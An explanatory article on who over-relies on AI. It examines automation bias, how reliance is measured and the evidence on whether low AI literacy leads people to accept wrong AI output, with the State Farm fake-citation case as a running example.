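# Who over-relies on AI: AI literacy, automation bias and other differences between users

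## What overreliance, automation bias and AI literacy mean

Overreliance on AI means accepting wrong AI output or delegating a task to an AI system that it cannot do well. Researchers first studied the problem in older automation, such as aircraft systems, and chatbots have since spread it to offices, clinics and courts. A common explanation for why some people over-rely more than others is that they know too little about AI. Other possible explanations include differences in subject knowledge, trust, thinking style, self-confidence, age and habits of use. The evidence for all of these explanations is uneven.

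In August 2026, for example, a lawyer defending the insurer State Farm in a Los Angeles lawsuit admitted that she had used an AI tool called Irys to prepare court filings, and that seven of the cases cited across eight filings did not exist. Some case titles were also wrong, and some quotations did not appear in the cases she had cited. According to CalMatters' *State Farm defense lawyers admit AI generated fake cases in LA lawsuit* (2026), she had thought that Irys was tied to her firm's subscription to Westlaw, a legal research service, and that the citations had been through an internal check, which they had not. The homeowner's lawyers found the errors. A judge ordered the attorney to pay $999.99. That is one cent below the sum that would have triggered a mandatory notice to the State Bar of California, according to Law360's *State Farm Attorney Sanctioned $999.99 For AI Hallucinations*.

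### Overreliance, trust and dependence

The lawyer over-relied when she filed the citations. Passi and Vorvoreanu (2022), in *Overreliance on AI*, a literature review for Microsoft, say overreliance occurs when users start accepting incorrect AI outputs. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, also count inappropriate delegation as overreliance. They stress that overreliance is a behaviour, not a feeling or an attitude, and regard it as typically unintentional. A programmer who accepts AI-written code with a security hole has over-relied, even if they had the skill to spot it.

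The behaviour has to be reliance on AI, though. The lead trial lawyer for State Farm took responsibility for the same false citations, but he had relied on a colleague and told the court he had not known that the colleague was using AI.

Trust is an attitude, so it can differ from reliance, which is behavior. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), a study of how people choose among AI advisers, describes trust as a willingness to accept vulnerability to another party, and reliance as whether people act on that party's advice. People sometimes accept advice despite reservations about the system that gave it. Ibrahim and colleagues note that they may do so to save time or reduce workload, for example. A lawyer who thought Irys unreliable, but filed its citations anyway because a deadline was close, would have over-relied on it with very little trust. A questionnaire about trust is therefore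 not enough to measure reliance, which requires a record of what people did.

Underreliance, the opposite error, means rejecting or ignoring AI output that is right. Appropriate reliance means accepting AI output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Overreliance and underreliance can both be common in the same group of people. In the experiment behind *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), the AI advice was right in 75% of trials. Participants overrode right advice in 20.8% of all trials and wrong advice in 9.7%, so they rejected about 28% of the right advice and accepted about 61% of the wrong advice.

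Those figures also show why a single score for appropriate reliance can mislead. Participants relied appropriately in about 64% of trials. If they had accepted all the AI's advice, they would have scored 75%, with no underreliance and the worst possible overreliance. The experiment also varied how much detail and explanation came with the advice, and the version with the most of both raised appropriate reliance from 61.8% to 66.9%. The gain came from participants following the AI more often, and they got no better at telling right advice from wrong.

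Overreliance is relying on a particular wrong output on a particular occasion, whereas long-term dependence is a pattern of substituting AI for one's own judgement, learning and practice over months or years. Ibrahim and colleagues note that each can occur without the other. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which clinicians' ability to detect tumours unaided fell by 6% within three months of AI support being introduced. That loss could have happened even if every suggestion the clinicians accepted had been correct.

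### Automation bias and its two errors

Automation bias is a person's tendency to favour automated output over contrary evidence or their own judgement. It can lead to overreliance, partly because people prefer mental shortcuts to the effort of checking. Overreliance can also occur without automation bias. For example, someone who asks a chatbot about a subject they know nothing about may accept a wrong answer because they have no knowledge or evidence that contradicts it.

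Automation researchers distinguish two kinds of error. A commission error is acting on wrong advice from an automated system, as the lawyer did when she used Irys's false citations in her filings. An omission error is missing a problem because the system did not flag it. For example, a radiologist might overlook a tumour because software that marks suspicious areas on a scan left it unmarked. Bengio and colleagues report that studies in aviation and task monitoring found both errors with automated systems that did not use AI.

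Ibrahim and colleagues observe that the literature often describes overreliance in terms of commission errors. In the usual experiment, an AI system offers an answer and a person accepts or rejects it. This design can detect commission errors, but it reveals little about whether a person would miss something the system failed to mention.

### AI literacy, expertise and experience

AI literacy is the knowledge and skills a person needs to understand, use and critically evaluate AI systems. It includes knowing that a language model can invent a court case and describe it as confidently as a real one. Bengio and colleagues define it more roughly as the competency to use AI tools effectively and in a beneficial manner. That definition is adequate for describing what a course should teach, but not for testing whether literacy prevents overreliance. Accepting wrong answers is hardly an effective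 use of AI, so people who over-rely would count as less literate almost by definition. A researcher therefore has to measure the knowledge separately from the behaviour it is supposed to explain.

Domain expertise is knowledge of the task's subject, such as medicine for a doctor or law for a lawyer. The State Farm case shows how it differs from AI literacy. The lawyer had legal training and knew what a citation was for, but she was wrong about whether anything had checked the citations Irys produced. She had the expertise to look the cases up, but her belief that they had been checked gave her a reason not to.

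Task familiarity is how often a person has done a particular task before. It is narrower than domain expertise, since an experienced tax lawyer may never have drafted a motion in an insurance dispute. Frequency of AI use is easy to confuse with AI literacy because the two may well go together, but they are different. A person can use a chatbot every day for a year without learning how it produces an answer or where it tends to fail, particularly if nobody points out the mistakes, and someone who has studied language models closely may rarely use them. A survey that asks only how often people use AI therefore does not measure their AI literacy.

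### Evidence from outside the laboratory

The lawyer's mistake is listed as *Incident 1658* in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported AI harms. Ibrahim and colleagues counted the incidents involving overreliance in an earlier version of the database and found 147 among 1,339, or 11%.

Three language models, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, each labelled every incident from its title and description, using identical instructions. An incident counted as overreliance only if all three models marked it that way. The instructions covered cases in which people relied on AI without adequate verification or oversight, which is somewhat broader than accepting a wrong output. They excluded deepfake scams and purely technical failures.

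One author then coded a sample of 100 incidents by hand, without seeing the models' votes. The author's labels matched the models' in 78 of them. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance with a maximum of 1, was 0.528, which the paper calls moderate. The author disagreed with about three in ten of the incidents that the models had marked as overreliance. The paper also says the models labelled half the sample as overreliance, but its results table gives 37%, and the difference is not explained. The total of 147 is best taken as a rough figure.

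This is still enough to show that people over-rely on AI in ordinary life, and other records support it. CalMatters mentions a worldwide database of AI hallucinations in legal cases that had reached 1,922 entries. Computing's *West Midlands police admit AI error* describes how a false claim generated by Microsoft's Copilot helped justify banning visiting supporters from a football match in England.

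None of this gives a rate of overreliance, because nobody knows how many wrong answers users caught and rejected. Incident reports also show little about who over-relies, because they seldom include how much the person knew about AI and they leave out everyone who received a similar answer and checked it. To compare people, researchers need experiments in which they know when the AI is wrong and can see how each participant responds.

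### Three basic measures

Most of these experiments follow a design from older research on advice from other people. A participant answers a question, sees the AI's answer, and then gives a final answer. This design gives researchers three measures.

**Agreement with wrong advice** is the share of wrong-advice cases in which the final answer matches the AI's. If the AI is wrong on 10 questions and a participant ends up with its answer on 6 of them, the figure is 60%. This is the most direct measure of accepted errors, and it doesn't require participants to answer before seeing the advice. However, it includes mistakes they would have made alone.

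**Switch fraction** deals with that weakness. In *Knowing About Knowing*, He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023) define it as the number of decisions users changed to agree with the system, divided by the number on which they first disagreed with it. Suppose the same participant had already made the AI's mistake on 2 of the 10 questions, disagreed on the other 8, and then switched to the AI's answer on 4 of those. The switch fraction for wrong advice is 4 out of 8, or 50%.

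The two measures can differ widely. In one task in *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), where participants saw a consensus among three AI advisers, average agreement was 0.91 and the average switch fraction was 0.56. Agreement alone would suggest near-total deference, but participants did not switch in many of the cases where they had started with a different answer.

Both measures need separate totals for right and wrong advice, because a sensible user should switch to a correct answer. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) does this. When first answers are missing, it compares people who saw the advice with a control group who did not. If 60% of the control group disagree with a wrong AI answer, but only 30% of the advised group do, the advice has changed the answers of half the people who would otherwise have disagreed.

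**Weight of advice** applies to numerical estimates. It is the distance a person moves towards the AI's estimate, divided by the distance they could have moved:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (AI's estimate − first estimate)

Weight of advice measures how far people move from their first estimate toward the advice they receive. Zero means they ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it completely. A participant who guesses 100, sees the AI's estimate of 200 and settles on 140 has a weight of advice of 0.4. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), a forecasting experiment, the figure was 0.41 for advice from a personal AI and 0.44 for advice from a human expert. The calculation left out cases where the advice was within five units of the first forecast, because dividing by a very small gap produces extreme ratios. A high weight of advice is evidence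 of overreliance only when the AI's estimate was bad.

Studies do not all define an "overreliance" score the same way. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of such measures, gives a formula that counts the correct first answers that participants changed to incorrect ones because of AI advice, then divides by all initial disagreements with the AI, including those in which the AI was right. If the participant above also disagreed with the AI on 12 questions that it had answered correctly, this formula would give her a score of 4 out of 20, or 20%, even though she had done nothing differently. The difference between a score of 20% in one study and 60% in another may therefore come from the formulas used.

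All three measures assume a separate decision with a known right answer, and conversations with chatbots often have neither. For example, a legal brief may contain thirty sound paragraphs and one invented case, and its author may have reworked the text over several rounds of prompting. For such work, Ibrahim and colleagues suggest supplementary measures, such as how much of the AI's text remains in the final draft and whether users click through to the sources. These are useful, but a low click rate shows only that users rarely checked the sources, not that they accepted something false.

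### The claim about who is at risk

Microsoft's *Overreliance on AI Risk Identification and Mitigation Framework*, which Passi, Vorvoreanu and Kikin-Gil (2025) wrote for product teams, states the common view of who over-relies in its most compact form. As one part of assessing a product's risk, it asks teams how overreliance differs across user groups, meaning sets of users who share characteristics that may change how they rely on the system. It then names four characteristics that make overreliance more likely:

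- low AI literacy
- little or no domain expertise
- little familiarity with the task
- a high level of trust in AI overall

The last of these is close to what psychologists call dispositional trust, a person's general readiness to trust technology before using a particular system. Situational trust is trust in one system during one task. The State Farm lawyer's confidence in Irys was situational and rested on a mistaken belief about that product. Of the four characteristics, only low AI literacy clearly fits what she told the court.

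Microsoft calls the research behind the list "emerging", and the seven references its guidance gives under user characteristics support that description. Three concern programming with AI, and the others range from creative work to students' cognitive abilities. Only *The Who in XAI* (2024), by Ehsan and colleagues, has people's background in AI as its stated subject. It deals with how they perceive AI explanations, and perceiving an explanation favourably is not the same as accepting a wrong answer.

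Ibrahim and colleagues discuss a somewhat different list of user factors, including expertise, a disposition to trust and a low need for cognition, meaning little enjoyment or pursuit of effortful thinking. They treat AI literacy mainly as a remedy, something to teach people so that they can better judge when to rely on AI. It is plausible that this would work, and the State Farm case makes it more so, since knowing one correct fact about Irys might have led the lawyer to look up her citations. But a single case cannot show that people who know more about AI accept fewer of its errors.

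## How automation bias produces overreliance

Users come to accept wrong AI advice in a few steps. The advice draws their attention away from other evidence and gives them an answer they would otherwise have to work out. Checking that answer also takes work, so they check it briefly or not at all, then accept it. Researchers disagree about which step contributes most to overreliance. This matters for identifying who is at risk, because knowing more about AI might persuade someone to check an answer but would do little for someone whose attention had already moved away from other evidence.

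In the classic demonstration of automation bias, a 1992 experiment by Mosier and colleagues, pilots faced a simulated engine fire and an automated checklist that wrongly advised them to shut down the engine that was not burning (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026, *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*). Cockpit indicators contradicted the advice, yet 75% of the pilots followed it. With a traditional checklist, 25% made the same mistake, so the automated checklist accounts for about 50 of the 75 percentage points. The experiment is old, and its figures are a poor guide to how often people accept wrong answers from a chatbot, but it showed that trained professionals can follow automated advice against the evidence of their own instruments.

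### Attention, effort and trust

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, explain overreliance mainly through attention. They reviewed research on automation bias and on complacency, which means monitoring an automated system too little. Complacency occurs when people have several tasks at once and their manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. For instance, a pilot busy with the radio may stop checking the altitude that the autopilot is supposed to control. Parasuraman and Manzey argue that automation bias has a similar cause. A user can have contradicting evidence in plain view and still give it too little attention to notice the conflict.

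Mosier, Skitka and their colleagues put more weight on saving effort. Mosier's team defined automation bias in 1998 as errors that come from using automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing", a heuristic being a mental shortcut. The idea rests on the psychological hypothesis that people are "cognitive misers", who spend as little mental effort on a decision as they can. On this account, users could look at the other evidence but see no need because they already have an answer. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease medicine, cites a study that fits this account, in which a computer had wrongly read electrocardiograms as showing atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in a quarter of cases, and 10% led to unnecessary drug treatment.

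Other researchers blame excessive trust, but Skitka's results on this are mixed. In a study from 2000, her team found only a fairly weak relationship between believing that computers make better decisions and committing commission errors. In their earlier work, the same belief had strongly predicted whether people followed a computer's recommendation against other information. The team thought the results differed because the earlier participants could easily see all the relevant data. Which source people believe matters a lot when contradicting evidence is in front of them, but if they have to look for that evidence, more depends on whether they make the effort.

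Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish between weak and strong automation bias. In the weak form, users follow the system without consulting accessible evidence against it. In the strong form, they know about the evidence and follow the system anyway. The State Farm lawyer's error resembles the weak form, since she could have looked up the seven cases but did not. Patriot missile crews in the 2003 Iraq War came closer to the strong form. They followed the system's automated threat classification although they had noticed that some of its displays were wrong, and the missiles hit a British and an American aircraft, killing three aircrew. The crews' case does not clearly fit the strong form, because knowing that a system is unreliable is different from having evidence that a particular aircraft is friendly.

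### When checking is hard

Lyell and Coiera (2017), in *Automation bias and verification complexity*, reviewed the evidence and found automation bias even in people who had only one task to do, although researchers had traditionally treated it as a problem of divided attention. These tasks typically involved diagnosis, and the automated advice was complex to check. For example, a radiologist with no distractions can still over-rely on software that marks a suspicious area, because checking the mark may mean repeating most of the original work. Lyell and Coiera link the bias to cognitive load, the mental work a decision demands. They also warn that few of the studies reported whether the bias was statistically significant compared with a control condition.

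*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* reports an experiment in which participants using prescribing software missed errors when it gave no alert, and made commission errors by acting on alerts that were clinically wrong. Between 52% and 66% of participants made commission errors, depending on the condition. Neither task complexity nor interruptions had any effect, although the researchers had expected both to increase errors. One possible reason complexity had no effect is that a complex prescription is not always hard to check. If a drug reference lists the dangerous combination, looking it up takes about as long for a complicated case as for a simple one.

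*Check the box!* reports from a study of AI tools for preselecting job applicants that how much people check affects the quality of their decisions. Explanations can help or hurt because they affect how much people check. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a paper on AI systems that audit software, cites research in which explanations increased overreliance and other research in which they reduced it. They reduced it when checking the AI's output was easy relative to doing the task alone. For example, a lawyer can check an answer in seconds if the explanation points to the relevant clause of a contract, but three paragraphs of plausible reasoning may only give her more to verify.

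### A simple model of the decision to check

A small model shows where differences between users could enter. It is an illustration, with invented numbers, and nobody does this arithmetic before reading a chatbot's answer. Suppose a user checks an answer only if the expected benefit is greater than the cost:

(1 − q) × d × L > c

Here q is the user's estimate of the probability that the AI is correct, and d is the chance that checking would reveal an error if there were one. L is the loss from accepting an error, and c is the effort of checking, in the same units as L. In the table, L is 100 and c is 5.

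| User | q | d | Expected benefit of checking | What the user does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Believes the AI is almost always right | 0.98 | 0.8 | 1.6 | Accepts |
| Expects more errors and would usually spot them | 0.85 | 0.8 | 12 | Checks |
| Expects more errors but would seldom spot them | 0.85 | 0.3 | 4.5 | Accepts |

Knowledge of AI mainly affects q, the user's confidence in the AI's output. A lawyer who learns that language models invent court cases should become less confident in their citations. But learning how well AI performs can raise q, so more knowledge need not mean more checking. Domain expertise mainly affects d, the chance of spotting an error, since a doctor is more likely than a patient to recognise a dangerous dose. It may also lower c, the burden of checking, because experts know where to look. c is also lower for people who enjoy effortful thinking, and higher for anyone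 facing a deadline. If c rose from 5 to 15, none of the three users would check.

The effect of each characteristic also depends on the others. At a cost of 5, a user with a d of 0.8 checks if they believe the AI is wrong more than about 6% of the time, while for a user with a d of 0.3 the threshold is about 17%. A course that lowered q from 0.98 to 0.85 would therefore lead the first user to start checking, but the second would still accept every answer. If real users behave at all like this, AI literacy could protect people who know the subject much more than people who don't.

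Accepting an answer without checking is not always a bias. If the AI is right 98% of the time, as the user in the top row of the table believes, skipping the check is sensible, though the user will still over-rely on the occasional wrong answer. But if the AI's true accuracy is 85%, the user has overestimated it and is skipping a check worth 12 to save 5.

The model assumes that users make some kind of decision about whether to check, but users whose attention is elsewhere may make no such decision. It also fits omission errors badly, because when the system outputs nothing, the user has no answer to check. Finally, it covers only what happens up to the point where the user looks at the evidence, so it cannot explain why someone who has seen evidence against the system's answer still accepts it.

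### How widespread the effect is

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) found that most people in an ordinary sample did not resist wrong advice, which suggests that accepting it is not limited to credulous or poorly informed people. The paper reports five experiments with 3,132 participants in total. Participants were asked six hard questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*, and could decline to answer any of them. Some also had access to advice from an AI model, Step 3.5 Flash. The researchers chose questions that the model nearly always got wrong, because following good advice is sensible and would reveal little about overreliance.

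In the first experiment, participants without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, and those who could consult it declined 6%. The live model sometimes failed to respond, so the researchers repeated the experiment with recorded answers. This time, those without AI declined 44% and those with access declined 3%. A later experiment also asked participants how confident they were. When participants weren't paid for accuracy, average confidence was 30 out of 100 without AI and 76 with access to it.

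The last experiment, with 853 participants, automatically displayed the AI's answer beside each question, much as search engines now do. It also tested incentives: half the participants earned 10 cents for each correct answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer. In the table, the share of wrong answers is 100% minus the other two shares.

| Condition | Correct | Declined to answer | Wrong |
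|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, no incentive | 27% | 35% | 38% |
| AI, no incentive | 7% | 1% | 92% |
| No AI, incentive | 27% | 39% | 34% |
| AI, incentive | 14% | 7% | 79% |

Participants who had AI and no incentive declined to answer only 1.2% of the questions on average. Each participant had six questions, so at most about 7% of participants declined even once. There was therefore no large group of careful users who admitted that they did not know instead of relying on the AI.

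The score for correct answers was only 7%, which suggests that many participants copied the AI's advice. Marcoccia and colleagues describe the recorded AI answers as incorrect, but two of the eighteen would count as correct under their own answer key. One said the turtle was green, and the other described a football kit as white with blue trim. Someone who copied every answer could therefore have scored up to about 11% on average.

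Some of this overreliance probably came from people who had never seen the films, and did not involve automation bias. But that cannot explain all of it, because participants with AI answered more questions and got fewer right. As Marcoccia and colleagues point out, some must have given up correct answers they knew or could have reached.

Incentives helped only a little. In the last experiment, they doubled the share of correct answers among people shown AI advice, from 7% to 14%, and made no difference among people without it. (One sentence in the paper reverses this result, but the tables are clear.) In the two experiments where participants had to request advice and some had money at stake, the incentive reduced requests from 5.4 to 4.9 out of six in one and from 5.3 to 4.5 in the other. This fits the model, in which a larger loss from an error makes checking more worthwhile. Still, 79%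 of answers were wrong in the group with both AI advice and an incentive. Under the payment rule, that works out to an average loss of about 39 cents over the six questions, compared with 4 cents for people without AI. The researchers had predicted that AI would weaken the effect of incentives on willingness to decline, but none of the three experiments that tested this prediction supported it.

The stakes were small, the questions were trivia, and the AI was wrong almost every time, unlike the systems people normally use. The researchers did not record whether participants looked anything up elsewhere. They also measured no user characteristics, so these data can't show whether the people who resisted the advice knew more about AI.

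People sometimes rely on advice too little. University of Milano-Bicocca's *AI gives us access to plenty of advice* (2026) describes two experiments in which 89 participants received advice from seven artificial advisers of varying skill and confidence. The advice improved their performance, but by less than it could have, partly because they gave too much weight to their own judgement. The results may differ from those for the film questions because these participants had a judgement of their own to defend.

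### A stable trait or a response to the situation

Most of the evidence here shows that changing the situation changes how much people over-rely. This suggests that automation bias is not a stable trait that researchers could test for once to predict who will over-rely on other tasks and systems. Replacing one checklist with another greatly changed how many pilots shut down the wrong engine. Ten cents a question made people ask for less advice. In Skitka's research, holding people accountable for accuracy reduced commission errors. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) reports that warnings made participants in experiments in a medical setting less likely to take on an AI's biases.

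Automation bias also depends on the system's design. According to Jovchevski and colleagues' summary of a review by Parasuraman and Manzey, bias was greater when an aid recommended a specific action than when it only supported the user's analysis. It was also greater when users were not shown how confident the system was in each case. Other influences included workload, time limits, accountability and individual differences.

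Overreliance could still be a trait, because an incentive can lower a group's average reliance while the same people remain the most and least reliant. To find out, researchers would have to give the same participants several tasks with several AI systems and check whether the same people over-rely across them. With a single task, researchers cannot distinguish a person who generally defers to AI from one who happened to know nothing about the questions.

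Overreliance probably depends on both the person and the task. A lasting dislike of effortful thinking could make no difference when checking takes one click but matter a great deal when it takes an hour. The same would be true of a general readiness to trust technology. So a study that finds no difference between two groups on an easy-to-check task doesn't show that they would behave alike on a hard-to-check one.

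### Advice that fits what people already believe

Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc, who study public administration, raise the more basic objection that people may not defer to machines as such, but follow advice selectively when it suits their prejudices. In their first experiment, participants saw a prediction of a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence. Some were told that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert. Participants did not defer more to the algorithm than to the expert. In a second experiment, participants were more inclined to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. Again, it made no significant difference whether the advice came from an algorithm or a person. The selective pattern did not appear in a later experiment with Dutch civil servants, which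 took place soon after a national scandal over a discriminatory algorithm.

Police officers have shown a milder version of the same behaviour. *‘Just like I thought’* describes an experiment in which Dutch officers used a mock predictive policing system. They trusted and followed recommendations that agreed with their professional intuition, and explaining the recommendations did not change their trust. Officers who behave this way can catch a faulty recommendation that strikes them as wrong, but they are unlikely to let a sound one correct their mistakes.

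The objection is right that agreement matters, but it does not rule out automation bias. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc compared an algorithm with a human adviser, so they tested whether people defer more to machines than to experts. People who defer equally to both will still accept wrong answers from AI. Selective adherence also cannot explain the film experiments, because hardly anyone has prior beliefs about details such as the colour of a cartoon turtle. Selective adherence is better understood as another route to accepting wrong answers. When an answer matches what a user already thinks, the user has more confidence in it and less reason to check.

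This route is easy to miss in an experiment. *What's the Difference?* (2026), a study of AI-assisted self-diagnosis, cites research on pathologists who estimated the percentage of tumour in a sample. When the AI's estimate matched a pathologist's own wrong one, it reinforced the mistake. Time pressure weakened this effect, the opposite of what the checking model would predict. The switch fraction would not capture these errors, and measuring agreement with wrong advice would not distinguish them from errors the AI did nothing to reinforce. Asking participants how confident they are before and after they see the advice would show whether it had reinforced their mistake.

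## Whether low AI literacy raises overreliance

The evidence that people who know little about AI accept more of its mistakes is weaker than the idea's popularity suggests. The idea is plausible, since these people have less reason to look for mistakes. But measures of AI literacy barely agree with one another, and few studies record how often people accept a wrong answer. Some of the best-known results are about other things, such as how much people want to use AI or how often they change their minds after hearing its advice.

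### Self-ratings and knowledge tests

Most measures of AI literacy are questionnaires in which people rate themselves. *Beyond AI Literacy* (Verí, 2026) describes a 2024 review that found 16 AI literacy scales, 13 of them self-reports. One self-report scale, SNAIL, measures how well people think they understand AI technically, appraise it critically and apply it in practice. Another, *MAILS* (2023), is also designed to measure self-efficacy, meaning people's confidence in their ability to solve problems and learn when dealing with AI.

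Knowledge tests have right and wrong answers. *How to Assess AI Literacy* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) gave both kinds of question to teachers in Taiwan. *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (Tully, Longoni and Appel, 2025) built two knowledge tests. The table shows some of their items.

| Type | Source | Item | Answer that scores highest |
|---|---|---|---|
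| Self-report | Zhang and colleagues | "I can distinguish between AI and non-AI devices." | Strongly agree |
| Self-report | Zhang and colleagues | "I am skilled in using AI applications to help me complete daily tasks." | Strongly agree |
| Test | Zhang and colleagues | Which of four tasks suits a chatbot with a high "temperature", a setting that makes its output more varied? | Brainstorming new character designs for a game |
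| Test | Tully and colleagues | How do supervised machine learning algorithms learn? | From labelled data |
| Test | Tully and colleagues | Can an algorithm's results be biased against particular groups? | Yes, even with correct data and training |

Self-ratings and test scores agree very little. Among the 288 teachers who answered both sets of questions, the correlations between the two ranged from 0.07 to 0.24, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Even at 0.24, self-ratings account for only about 6% of the variation in test scores.

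Verí pooled three other studies that compared people's overall self-rating with their overall test score. The correlations were 0.21, 0.04 and 0.05, and the pooled correlation was 0.055 (95% confidence interval −0.047 to 0.156). All three studies came from one research programme, surveyed German speakers and used versions of MAILS, so the pooled result may not hold elsewhere. The largest study also reported a p-value that is inconsistent with its correlation. Unreliable tests probably don't explain the weak correlations, because test scores in the two larger studies correlated with scores on another knowledge test at 0.58 and 0.59.

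Some people overrate their AI literacy and others underrate it. Zhang and colleagues sorted their teachers into six groups. One group of 43 rated themselves highly but did less well on the test, while another group of 59 rated themselves low but scored near the average. Together they made up about a third of the sample. When the researchers separated the teachers by whether they had studied AI literacy before, overestimation appeared only among those who had. The paper's discussion section contradicts this, describing overestimation as milder among those teachers than among the rest.

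Self-ratings of AI literacy can reflect confidence instead of knowledge. Someone who uses a chatbot every day and has never noticed a mistake can sincerely rate themselves as skilled with AI, while an engineer who knows how the system fails might rate themselves lower. If confident people also accept more of what a chatbot tells them, researchers who rely on self-ratings could conclude that literacy causes overreliance when confidence is the cause.

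Self-reports can still be informative when the questions are about habits. Verí describes a 13-item questionnaire on critical thinking in AI use, covering verification, motivation and reflection. People with higher scores used more ways of verifying information and judged claims more accurately in a fact-checking task with a GPT-based tool. Perhaps people can report their habits more accurately than they can rate their own knowledge.

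Tests have a different weakness, because much of what they cover has little to do with catching errors. The longer test that Tully and colleagues built has 25 questions, including one on a security standard for payment cards and another on the privacy of health records. The shorter one has 17 questions, which the researchers chose from sets written by Claude and ChatGPT. Neither test has a question about whether a language model can invent a source, so a person could get full marks on both and still rely on court cases that a model made up.

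General knowledge of AI may also be a poor predictor of how people perform with it. In *AI Literacy Assessment Revisited* (2025), a scenario-based test was significantly related to trainees' performance on two applied competition tasks, while a more knowledge-based test was less predictive overall. The knowledge-based test did better on a task that required trainees to explain their choices. Researchers could observe people working with AI instead of using questionnaires or tests, but *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) finds few studies that do.

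### Lower literacy and greater receptivity

Most people expect those who know more about AI to be keener to use it. In four surveys by Tully and colleagues, 64% to 74% of respondents predicted this. The researchers also asked 36 executives at a European insurance company, who all said they would aim AI products at customers with higher AI literacy.

The seven studies that followed mostly found the opposite. In one, 234 undergraduates took the 25-question test and then said how they would use a chatbot for four writing assignments, on a five-point scale from not using it to submitting its text as written. Students with lower scores were more willing to use it. In another, 1,006 American adults rated on a seven-point scale whether they would prefer a human or an AI to do tasks such as designing a business plan or coming up with a funny story. Each extra correct answer on the test was associated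 with a rating 0.10 points closer to the human, so two people one standard deviation apart in literacy would differ by nearly half a point.

The link was weaker in a study of 1,000 people that asked about AI products and services in general, where the same comparison gives a difference of about a tenth of a point on a seven-point scale. The first of the seven studies compared 27 countries and found that people were less receptive to AI where AI expertise was more common. But it measured expertise using job titles, coding activity and coursework, which describe a country's specialists better than its general public.

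Tully and colleagues attribute the pattern to a sense that AI is magical. Participants with lower literacy agreed more with statements such as "Artificial intelligence seems like wizardry", and they reported more awe. For example, someone who believes that predicting whether a joke is funny takes a sense of humour may be amazed that a computer can do it, while someone who knows that the computer matches patterns in data is less likely to be amazed. Participants with lower literacy also rated AI as less capable and feared its effect on humanity more, so a better opinion of AI does not explain why they were more receptive to it.

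This explanation implies that the link should disappear when a task does not seem to need human qualities. In the seventh study, which had 1,006 participants, it reversed for such tasks. Some participants considered tasks such as writing an opinion piece for a news outlet, and those with lower literacy were again more receptive to AI. Others considered related tasks, such as checking the outlet's facts and sources, and those with higher literacy were more receptive. So even saying that people with low literacy are generally more receptive to AI would be too broad.

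The seven studies also measured receptivity rather than overreliance. They recorded preferences, intentions and reported use, but not whether anyone accepted a wrong answer. Keen users see more wrong answers but may catch a larger share of them. Suppose one person asks a chatbot 100 questions, gets 10 wrong answers and accepts three, while another asks 20, gets two wrong answers and accepts both. The first person accepts more errors in total, but only 30% of the errors they see, compared with 100% for the second.

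The findings are closer to the other part of overreliance, delegating to AI a task it cannot do well. People with lower AI literacy were more willing to hand over work that seems to need human judgement or feeling. This preference could lead to overreliance if AI did that work badly, but Tully and colleagues did not test how well AI did it. They also measured literacy without trying to change it, so some other difference between the groups may explain the link. The link remained after they accounted for general knowledge, readiness to adopt technology and other factors, which makes some obvious alternative explanations less likely.

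### AI background and changed answers

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, came closer to measuring reliance because they recorded decisions. About 9,000 adults in nine countries judged whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an adversary's. After five practice rounds with feedback, participants completed ten timed scenarios. In each, they gave an answer, usually saw a recommendation from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could then keep their answer or switch. The researchers randomized whether the recommendation was right or wrong.

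The researchers expected people who knew nothing about AI to distrust it, those who knew a little to overestimate both AI and their own understanding of it, and those who knew a lot to rely on it about as much as they should. They compare this pattern to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge of a subject become overconfident. The results roughly matched their prediction. The table gives the predicted chance that a participant would switch after seeing a recommendation from the AI.

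| Measure of AI background | At the lowest level | At the peak | At the highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined index | 20% | 25% | 16% |
| Familiarity | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Knowledge | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| Experience | 20% | 25% | 18% |

The combined index mostly measures exposure to AI. Two-fifths of it is familiarity, which is whether people had heard about AI from friends, the news or elsewhere. Another two-fifths is experience, which covers coding and the use of applications that people recognised as AI. The remaining fifth is knowledge, tested by two quiz questions so hard that only 25 participants got both completely right. The index runs from 0 to 1, and someone with the greatest familiarity and experience could score 0.8 without getting any of the quiz right. A perfect quiz score with no familiarity or experience would give 0.2, slightly below the average of 0.23.

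There is also less evidence for the fall to 16% than for the rise to 25%. The published coefficients imply that 16% is the prediction for an index of 1, but nobody scored above 0.86. At 0.86 the same equation gives about 19%, close to the figure for people with no background. The equation peaks at an index of about 0.42, and at least three-quarters of the sample scored below that, so for most participants it predicts more switching as background increases. The unadjusted averages peak earlier, near the middle of the sample, and then decline, so the fall is probably not just a product of the equation.

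A more serious limitation is that these figures combine right and wrong recommendations, so a group that switches 25% of the time could be making better decisions than one that switches 16% of the time. Unlike the switch fraction, the figures also include rounds where the participant and the AI already agreed.

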